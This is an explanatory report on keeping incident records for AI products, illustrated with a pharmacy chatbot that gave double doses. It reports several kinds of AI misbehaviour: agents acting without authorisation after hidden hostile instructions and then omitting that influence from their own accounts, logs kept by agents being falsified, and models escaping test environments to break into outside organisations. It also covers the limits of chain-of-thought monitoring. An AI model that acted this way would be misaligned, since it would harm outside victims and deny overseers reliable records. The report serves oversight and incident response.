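A change that prevents a failure doesn't always identify its original cause, a limit that *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges in its own scoring. A dosage check, for example, would stop the pharmacy's chatbot from recommending a double dose whether the fault lay in the leaflet or the model.

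### How much weight a reasoning trace can bear

Reasoning traces help investigators find mistakes, even though they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. In Xu and Gao's audit, three language models located planted errors in 56% to 59% of one system's runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, and in 11% to 15% when they couldn't.

Finding a mistake in the reasoning is easier than showing what caused it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process (which steps did the model take?) from questions about influence (why did it give this answer?). "Chain of thought", or CoT, means a reasoning trace. In the pharmacy case, a process question is whether the chatbot compared the two tablet strengths, and an influence question is whether the old leaflet led it to the double dose. As the title indicates, a reader of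 the trace can get such questions wrong even when the model needed the written reasoning to do the task.

Yun and colleagues give a small example of an agent's account omitting a likely influence on its actions. They had agents list the inputs they relied on before each action, and hid hostile instructions in some of the documents. In 54 such runs, they counted four incidents in which an agent took an unauthorised action. Each time, the agent's list for that action omitted the document with the hostile instructions, although in two of the runs it had listed the document earlier. An investigator who trusted the lists for those actions would have missed this likely influence. The four incidents involve one model and one task, and the lists were short statements, not full reasoning traces. The researchers also did not prove that the document caused each action.

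In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers at several AI companies and universities similarly judge that traces are a valuable but imperfect way to catch bad intentions, and that some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, each of which can fail in its own ways.

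Often the company has no full trace to save. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what developers offered their customers in May 2026. OpenAI supplied only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could supply the full text or a summary for some models, but left the reasoning out by default for its most capable ones. One of Anthropic's settings also lets the model decide when to think and for how long, so some answers may come with no reasoning at all. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to investigate after an incident.

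A saved trace is good evidence of what the model wrote but weaker evidence of why it acted. A mention in the trace deserves more weight than an omission. If the chatbot's trace quotes the withdrawn leaflet, staff can test whether the leaflet contributed to the failure, but if the trace never mentions it, they still can't rule it out. A record should also state whether the saved text is the full trace or a summary, because another model writes the summary and leaves some of the trace out.

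### Showing that nobody has changed the log

Reconstructing a failure from its log assumes that the log is genuine. After an incident, the company that keeps the log may have a motive to alter it, because the contents could be embarrassing. A tamper-evident log, which allows later changes to be detected, usually relies on a hash chain.

A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

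h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, and || joins two pieces of text. The chain begins from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the pharmacy's log has three entries, and someone later changes the second so that the manager appears to have learned of the overdose at 11:10 instead of 08:40. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
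|---|---|---|
| 1. 08:15, customer reports overdose | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 08:40 (changed to 11:10), manager told | a94b | 5f20 |
| 3. 11:30, chatbot switched off | 03df | e817 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. The forger could replace a94b with 5f20, but entry 3 would then fail, because its stored fingerprint depends on a94b. Replacing entry 3's fingerprint as well makes the whole chain consistent again. Anyone who controls the entire log can do this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a working system of this kind, states that only a copy of the fingerprints held elsewhere would expose it. A single fingerprint can be enough. If the pharmacy had sent 03df to its insurer at noon, the insurer could show that the log had changed.

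A hash chain can't detect entries that were false when written or events that were never logged. If the manager's call never went into the log, every fingerprint is still correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another such system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For an AI agent, who writes the log matters more than how well the company seals it. The bank or the pharmacy's order system should keep its own record of the agent's requests.

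Sealing the log takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times slower than adding an item to a plain list in memory, but still very little compared with a model call that takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In the aiAuthZ design, the company can also delete personal data, such as a customer's words, and still verify the rest of the log, because the fingerprints cover a digest of each message instead of the stored message itself.

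## Official and industry guidance on recording decisions, containment and recovery

Responders have to write much of the incident record themselves: what they decided, whom they told, and why they thought the product was safe to restart. Most advice on how to do this comes from agency and company guidance, which is based on what experienced people believe works, but their experience with AI products is short.

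### The experience behind the guidance

Cybersecurity teams have the longest experience of incident response. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's response guide to a 1991 publication. The early editions helped organisations set up a response team, while the 2025 edition, by Nelson and colleagues, treats incident response as part of an organisation's overall security strategy. The guide draws on three decades of attacks on computer systems, but AI products can also cause harm without being attacked, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

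The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts this tradition to AI. Its incident types include harmful outputs and declining accuracy, but all five of its case studies concern attacks or a data breach. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, draws on a broader analysis of 169 AI incidents from 2021, which includes unintentional failures such as user error.

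Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a conceptual work that compares existing cybersecurity guidance with the needs of AI systems and illustrates its proposals with imagined future incidents.

The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 draw on the most recent experience. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train or test powerful agents, but say the practices may also suit deployers.

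ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, found that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh observes that few companies have updated their response plans for AI, and recommends the CoSAI framework as a starting point (Hengesbaugh, 2026, *Thought for the week*).

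NIST also regards the guidance as unfinished. In May 2026 it gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists the remaining work, which includes updating the 2025 guide, improving evidence collection, and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users. Incident records depend heavily on evidence collection and the division of responsibilities, so a company should treat current advice on both as informed opinion.

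### The US practices for AI agents

The US practices deal with control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to. NSA (2026) cites agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit weaknesses to gain access. Four of the ten practices cover preparation and detection. The other six apply once something has gone wrong, and each implies certain entries in the incident record.

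| Practice | What the record needs as a result |
|---|---|
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copies of logs, versions and agent memory, with the time of each copy and the name of the person who made it |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The time each measure took effect, and a check that the activity stopped |
| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Test results, the approver's name, and the remaining risks |
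| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Whom the company contacted, when, and what it gave them |
| 9. Notify government | The notice as sent, with its time |
| 10. Share information publicly | Each public statement, with what staff knew when they issued it |

NIST, NSA and CISA number their ten practices but want companies to consult all of them throughout an incident, so responders don't have to follow them in order. In a summary for the trade press, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) puts the word "then" between practices 5 and 6, which suggests that responders should finish collecting evidence before they shut anything down. The agencies only number the two. They also tell developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly when they detect an incident or near miss.

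A company can make some of these decisions in advance. The agencies recommend a control policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, some of them automatic. Robert Saul, who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, advises preparing a containment decision tree. Saul (2026) bases the tree on what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and on the consequences of doing nothing.

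The official advice is less clear about who should be able to stop a product. According to Johnson, the key practices call for executives to be personally involved in pausing or restarting a project, after staff have told them the risks. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December CISA urged faster containment and advance authorisation. That advice concerns intrusions by attackers using AI, but delay is the same problem with a faulty product, because an executive may be asleep when a chatbot starts recommending double doses.

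Executives could approve the conditions for a shutdown beforehand, let the staff on duty act on them, and keep the decision to restart for themselves. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes an "incident commander" accountable for taking a model offline and has an engineer carry it out, after consulting the legal team. A company using these roles should state in writing that an urgent shutdown doesn't have to wait for the lawyers.

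### The decision log

CoSAI recommends that every post-mortem include a timeline. A timeline shows when, for example, a manager switched off a chatbot, but a decision log also has to show why. Each entry needs the time, the decision, the person who made it, the facts known then, the options rejected, and the time of the next review.

If an automatic rule stops an agent or an AI system recommends a measure, the entry should name the rule or system, its version and the person who approved it. The AI Safety Institute envisages an AI "incident judge" that infers causes and decides how far to limit the damage. The best methods find the exact faulty step in only about half of natural failures, so a person should check such a judgment before the company relies on it to restart a product.

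Responders should write entries as they go because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. An entry written at 08:40 on the day of the incident can't be influenced by what responders learned at 10:20. By September, everyone at the pharmacy knows that a withdrawn leaflet caused the double doses, and a manager who writes an account then may sincerely remember suspecting the leaflet from the start, or may forget the reasons for an option that turned out badly.

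The pharmacy's decision log below uses job titles, though a real one should give names.

| Time | Decision | Who decided | Known at the time | Options rejected | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 08:15 | Open an incident record and call the manager | Duty pharmacist | One customer reports a double dose and a night in hospital; nobody has checked the conversation | Waiting for the hospital to confirm | 08:40 |
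| Tue 08:40 | Block answers about doses, leave the rest of the chatbot on | Manager | The saved conversation matches the complaint; cause unknown | Full shutdown, because customers also use the chatbot to find a pharmacy open at night | 08:50 |
| Tue 08:50 | Copy the conversation, index 41 and all settings before any repair | Engineer | The block is on; the index changed on Monday | Restoring index 40 at once, which would overwrite index 41 | 09:30 |
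| Tue 09:30 | Ask the developer to keep its logs and confirm the model version | Manager | The developer normally deletes logs after 30 days | Waiting until the cause is clear | 10:20 |
| Tue 10:20 | Phone the 11 other customers who got the double dose, then the eight who got a warning | Manager | 20 conversations used the withdrawn leaflet | Email, which customers might read too late | 11:30 |
| Tue 11:30 | Switch off the whole chatbot | Manager | A colleague got past the block by asking "Is one tablet enough?" | Adding more words to the block | Wed 16:00 |
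| Wed 16:00 | Keep the chatbot off | Manager | With a new check on tablet strength, 4 of 299 test answers still gave the double dose | Removing the leaflet and restarting without the check | Thu 15:00 |
| Thu 15:00 | Restart, with a pharmacist reading every answer about doses | Chief pharmacist | After a correction to the check, 299 of 299 test answers were safe | Restarting with dose answers still blocked | Fri 09:00 |

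The customer's lawyer might ask why the chatbot stayed on until 11:30 when the manager knew about the overdose at 08:40. If those two times are the only record, the company looks negligent. The decision log shows that the manager blocked answers about doses immediately and had a reason for leaving the rest on. It also shows that nobody discovered for almost three hours that the block was easy to get past, a mistake that a company writing its own account in September would be tempted to leave out.

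An entry made at the time can still be wrong, and a responder who expects a lawsuit may write it defensively. But it records what the writer claimed to know before the outcome was clear, so a reader can compare the claim with the logs and messages. Staff should therefore add corrections as new entries instead of editing old ones, and note in any late entry both when the event happened and when they wrote it down.

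The security training organisation SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their evidence or could only say they had found no sign of tampering. The pharmacy could meet the stricter test for its decision log by sending a fingerprint of the latest entry to its insurer at the end of each day.

### Saving evidence and stopping harm

Cybersecurity advice often favours observing an attack before containing it. A joint government advisory, summarised by Security Magazine, warns that containing an attack too early may alert the attacker, who may then change tactics. It also lists failing to preserve logs as a common mistake and recommends keeping them for at least a year.

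The warning about acting too early doesn't suit a faulty chatbot, which won't change tactics when staff block it. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. A faulty AI system can therefore keep harming people while responders watch it.

The pharmacy's chatbot gave 12 double doses in the 30.5 hours between the index update and the manager's decision to block dose answers. At that rate, spending ten minutes copying files before the block would have carried about a 6% chance of another double dose (1 − e^(−12 × 10/1,830), assuming steady traffic). The delay would have gained nothing, because the block deleted no evidence. The best first step is usually to stop the harm while leaving the faulty system intact. Staff can then copy the files and begin repairs once the copies are safe.

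Staff can copy some evidence in minutes: the conversation, the retrieved text, the system prompt, the settings, the version numbers and, for an agent, its current context and memory. If the index is too large to copy quickly, they can lock that version against changes. Searching every customer's conversations takes longer, as does a request to the developer, and neither should delay containment.

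CoSAI's framework lists common containment and repair measures. They differ in how much evidence they put at risk.

| Measure | What it can destroy | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Block a feature or tighten a filter | Little, if staff keep the old settings | The old settings |
| Switch off an agent | Its current context, and any memory it hasn't stored | Context and memory, if someone can copy them in time |
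| Roll back to an earlier model or index | The faulty version, if the older one overwrites it | The current version and its settings |
| Remove bad data | The document that misled the model | The document and its place in the index |
| Retrain or patch the model | The model that failed | The old model, or the developer's promise to keep it |

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning that a company discards an agent's working environment after the task. This gives the agent fewer places to leave files or instructions for later, but it can also destroy evidence, such as logs and the state of the agent's tools. The company therefore needs to copy both to separate storage before each disposal.

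Containment has to come first, even if it destroys evidence, when people face serious or permanent harm and no partial measure works, or when an agent is still acting on outside systems. Cutting the agent's network access may stop it while preserving its memory, but if that fails, staff should terminate it. They also need to look for anything the agent left running elsewhere. The agencies advise developers to map possible hiding places and communication channels beforehand.

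If an emergency measure destroys evidence, the log should state what was lost and why the company couldn't wait. This explanation lets a later reader assess the gap, which might otherwise look like concealment. Companies should be more cautious about repairs than emergency measures, partly because the EU AI Act restricts the changes providers can make to a system during an investigation before they inform the authorities.

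Good evidence also makes a more limited shutdown possible. The AI Safety Institute rates AI systems by observability (how well staff can see what a system is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can limit it).

| | Staff can control it | Staff can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | Rapid, targeted containment | They see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Staff can't observe it** | They can't find the cause, so they shut down too much | Nobody is managing the system |

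If the pharmacy hadn't saved the retrieved text, staff couldn't have told whether the fault affected one leaflet or every medicine. They would have had to warn everyone who had asked about a dose, instead of phoning 19 people.

The institute attributes part of the difficulty to AI systems that update themselves while running. This overstates the problem for a typical chatbot, whose model changes only when the developer replaces it. But the chatbot's documents and stored memory can change every day, so the advice to monitor them still holds.

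### What a recovery entry must prove

In addition to the containment check in practice 7, CoSAI wants companies to validate a model's performance, safety and legal compliance before they redeploy it. A recovery entry has to show how the company met these requirements. It should identify the tests of the fix, the result of rerunning the original trigger, who approved the restart, and the conditions for stopping the model again.

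The tests have to cover each cause separately. Removing the withdrawn leaflet would make the answers to the customer's question safe even if the model still overlooked mismatched tablet strengths. The pharmacy's staff therefore put the leaflet back into a test copy, switched on the new strength check, and repeated the question 299 times.

On Wednesday, four answers still gave the double dose, because the check couldn't read strengths written without a space, such as "250mg". On Thursday, after the correction, all 299 answers were safe. This gives 95% confidence that the fault now appears in fewer than 1% of answers under those conditions. Staff should also ask questions that the current leaflets answer correctly, because a check that blocks every dose would pass the safety test but make the chatbot useless.

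Rerunning the trigger means using both the exact original input and reworded versions of it. The reworded versions matter more if the developer retrains the model. CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later training, but a model trained on the failed question may answer it correctly and still fail on a close variant. The developer should therefore keep some variants out of the training data for testing.

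Rerunning an agent that broke out of its limits can be dangerous. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to use AI systems to attack their own controls only where actions beyond the task couldn't harm critical systems. The same precaution makes sense for a rerun, which should take place in an isolated environment where the agent can't reach real customers or outside networks.

The named approver should see the bad results as well as the good ones before approving a restart. The pharmacy's entry should show that the chief pharmacist knew about Wednesday's four failures and the remaining risk of up to 1%. Without that detail, the signature shows only that someone senior agreed to restart. For AI developers, Johnson reports that the agencies also recommend independent outside auditors, who could check the controls without sharing the company's interest in returning to service quickly.

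The conditions for stopping the product again should be specific enough for the person on duty to apply without a meeting. The pharmacy could decide that any pharmacist may switch the chatbot off after a single dose for the wrong tablet strength. A count of complaints would be a poor trigger, because only one of the twelve customers who got the double dose had complained by the time staff opened the record.

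### The communications file

Staff should save internal alerts in the communications file, with their recipients and times. They should record user reports in the user's own words, because a summary such as "customer unhappy with dosage advice" can hide an overdose. They should also keep messages to suppliers, even if nobody replies. If the pharmacy asks the developer at 09:30 to keep its logs, and the developer ignores the request and deletes them a month later, the message shows that the pharmacy tried to save them.

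The file should show whether affected people received the warning, as well as whether the company sent it. "Notified 11 customers" might mean that the pharmacy spoke to all 11 or left 11 voicemails. The entry for each call needs the time, the advice given, the outcome and, if the customer didn't answer, a plan for following up.

Companies should keep drafts that show what the writers knew, though drafts that differ only in style add little. Suppose a company drafts a statement that 12 customers received a double dose, but publishes "a small number" instead. There may be a good reason for the change, such as doubt about the count, but a later reader can't judge the change without the draft and the reason.

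CoSAI recommends pre-approved templates for internal and external messages. In its sample roles, communications staff write the external messages and the legal team is accountable for them. Templates save time, but a stock sentence such as "we are aware of no injuries" may be false when the message is sent. Someone should compare each message with the decision log before it goes out, and the incident file should name that person.

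Companies can receive warnings as well as send them. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. If another deployer told the pharmacy in February that the same model confuses tablet strengths, that message belongs in the file on the March incident, even if it is awkward for the company.

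An AI agent may harm people who have no connection with the company that runs it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, December 2026) criticised the US guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance partly addresses this by calling for coordination with affected parties (Practice 8) and telling developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents and send information.

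Both measures depend on the developer's cooperation, and the practices are voluntary. If another company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital may see only unfamiliar activity. The developer holds the logs that show what the agent read, copied or changed. Parnes's criticism is therefore strongest on access to evidence, since a victim that doesn't know what to ask for may receive little more than an apology.

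SANS asks organisations whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers. The request should cover the times the agent was active, the accounts it used, the data it reached, any copies it made, and proof that it has stopped. A developer that keeps a good incident record can send this information within hours. The affected organisation should save the request and the answer in its own file, because it may have to explain the breach to customers who have never heard of the developer.

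## Laws on reporting an incident to a regulator

Companies can be penalized for ignoring the laws on reporting incidents, but not for ignoring the US practices for AI agents. One event can fall under several of these laws, each with its own trigger and deadline. Some deal only with AI, while others cover cars, toys or medical devices, whether or not they contain AI.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
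|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | Developers of the most powerful models, if they signed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
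| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Public companies | 4 business days |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant incident affecting an essential service, such as electricity | Operator of the service | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
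| US consumer products, section 15(b) | Defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | 24 hours |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Accident that causes death or serious harm to health | Manufacturer | Without undue delay |
| US medical devices, 21 CFR 803 | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | Manufacturer; importers and hospitals have their own duties | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
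| EU Medical Device Regulation | Event that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US vehicles, standing general order (2025 version) | Crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use | Companies named in the order | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others |

### Which EU duties apply now

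The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties, and only one has practical effect so far. That duty, in Article 55, has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

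Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the timetable a few days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for most high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

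The amendment postpones only the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth, so the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, implies that it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so Article 73 has nothing to apply to yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also treats the reporting duty as starting in 2027 and 2028. That is the sensible reading, although no court has confirmed it.

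The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is still a draft. The Commission published it in September 2025 with a reporting form and took comments until November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the timetable changed. The draft also has gaps where the Commission planned to add examples.

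### What Article 73 will require

The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Act, a provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The pharmacy could therefore be the provider of its chatbot, while the developer is only the provider of the model inside it.

Harm can be reportable even if its link to the AI system is indirect. In one example from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. The draft counts any condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health, so the pharmacy customer's night under observation would probably qualify. It excludes harm from users' unexpected errors, unless the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

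A provider that doesn't have all the facts by the deadline can send an incomplete report and add to it later. For example, if a provider still doesn't know after two days whether a power failure is irreversible, the European Commission wants a first report anyway. This partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that some deadlines assume a finished root-cause analysis. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take its own measures, which can include a recall.

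During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The draft interprets such changes broadly to include software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data and edited log files. The pharmacy's engineer was therefore right not to restore index 40 over index 41.

The rule shouldn't stop a company from protecting people. The Act restricts investigations that alter the system, whereas blocking dose answers is an emergency measure. The provider also only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission. A cautious company would contain the harm, copy the evidence, send the authority a short message and then begin repairs.

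Deployers have a shorter deadline. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. A deployer that can't show when it informed the provider would struggle to prove which of them was late.

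Providers that fail to report face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

Where another EU law already requires an equivalent report, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. An electricity company would report an ordinary AI-related power cut under the NIS2 Directive. It would report under Article 73 if the AI systematically cut off low-income areas, which is one of the draft's examples. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars or aircraft.

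### What the EU requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. All three articles are in the postponed chapter.

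A six-month retention period is long enough for a report due in 15 days but too short for many legal claims. The record of a conversation from early March could lawfully be deleted in early September, about when the customer's lawyer writes to the pharmacy. Article 12 also doesn't list prompts, retrieved documents or outputs among the things to log, though it does require remote biometric identification systems to log the input data that produced a match. A log could therefore meet the legal minimum and still lack the inputs that mattered most in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

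Other laws set longer periods for different kinds of material.

| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system | At least 6 months |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Incident documentation under the EU code of practice | At least 5 years from the document's date or the incident, whichever is later |
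| A US medical device manufacturer's file on an event | 2 years from the event or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
| Technical documentation of an EU medical device | 10 years after the last device goes on the market; 15 for implants |
| Technical documentation of an EU consumer product | 10 years after the product goes on the market |
| Personal data in an EU manufacturer's register of complaints | No longer than necessary, and at most 5 years |

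The last row gives a maximum, so one incident record can contain some items the company must keep and others it must eventually delete.

### Reports on general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines are in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that developers have to report, as far as they know them.

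The initial report has seven items:

- the incident's start and end dates
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- any action the developer recommends to the authorities

The root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later. The developer has to record any unknown information as missing.

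The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If an incident takes ten weeks to resolve, reporting could therefore last more than four months. The Commission's form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. A company can add that label to its own copies so that later readers don't mistake an early guess for a conclusion.

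According to the code, the warning signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time the developer learns of it, so developers have to collect information before anything goes wrong. This is the strongest record-keeping duty among the AI-specific laws, but it covers only the model's developer, which holds only part of the evidence.

### US state and federal law

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that New York and Illinois give developers less time to report but use essentially the same definition.

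Such a report would leave most questions about an incident unanswered. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would need to know about a breach by an AI agent, including how the company detected the breach, how long detection and containment took, when it alerted the victims, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A good decision log would answer most of these questions, but none of the three state laws requires the company to hand one over.

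The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that cover only some incidents. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it if nobody loses money or data. Members of Congress have proposed a duty to report such behaviour early, but it isn't law.

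The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Fischer and Presta report that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised four layers of controls and audits. Because the accord is voluntary, it sets no legal deadline for reporting an incident.

### Product laws that apply with or without AI

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it has information that reasonably supports the existence of a hazard, even without proof that the product caused harm. The company has to identify the product, the defect and any injuries. If a robot lawnmower injures a child, the reporting question is the same whether the cause is a loose blade or a vision model.

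The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is narrower and requires a report only when an accident kills someone or seriously harms their health. The manufacturer must report the product's type and identification number, and the circumstances of the accident if it knows them. It must also keep an internal register of complaints and accidents. This is useful for AI products because a series of similar complaints may be the only sign of a fault that appears once in a hundred conversations.

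Medical device law covers more near misses. A US manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The EU regulation covers events that "might have led" to serious harm, and requires manufacturers to report on time even if they aren't sure an event qualifies. If the pharmacy's chatbot counts as a medical device, a double dose that a pharmacist catches at the counter could be reportable under both.

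The US device rules also come close to requiring a decision log. Manufacturers must document, in their file on each event, how they decided whether to report it. Inspectors can therefore examine a decision not to report, which would otherwise leave no record. AI companies would do well to keep similar records even where no law requires them.

For vehicles, a standing general order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies don't have to determine whether the software was at fault. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also brings in many crashes that the software did nothing to cause.

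### How the record decides when the clock starts

Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the event. The laws differ on what counts as knowing and on whose knowledge matters.

| Law | What starts the clock |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident; the report is due sooner if a link to the AI system is already reasonably likely |
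| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| US securities rules | The company decides that the incident matters to investors |
| US consumer products | Reportable information reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance |
| US medical devices | Any employee becomes aware of a reportable event |
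| US vehicles | The company receives notice from any source, including a complaint or a news report |

For large organisations, the CPSC normally allows five working days for information to reach the person responsible for reporting, and up to ten working days to investigate whether the event is reportable. The 24-hour reporting period begins once the company has, or should have, enough information.

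If the pharmacy's chatbot counts as a medical device, the 30 days under the US rule would start when the customer called the duty pharmacist at 08:15 on Tuesday. If the pharmacist waited until Friday to tell the manager, the company would have only 27 days left to report the incident.

In the EU, the same call would start the 15-day limit, but the pharmacy would have to report immediately once the manager found, at 08:40, that the saved conversation matched the complaint. That match made a link to the chatbot reasonably likely. The pharmacy wouldn't need to know about the withdrawn leaflet, which it learned of later that morning, before reporting.

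An incident record should give separate dates, rather than a single date of detection, for when an employee first heard of the event, when someone confirmed the harm, when a link to the AI system became likely, and when the company decided whether to report. That decision should have its own entry in the decision log, with the law considered and the reasons. If the company decides not to report, the entry should also include what new fact would change the decision.

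These times are harder to separate when an AI agent misbehaves during a test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A regulator would want to see what staff concluded in May and why, even though knowing about an escape is different from knowing about a break-in at another company.

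Waiting for certainty can also damage trust where no deadline applies. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a government health-statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, the company later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

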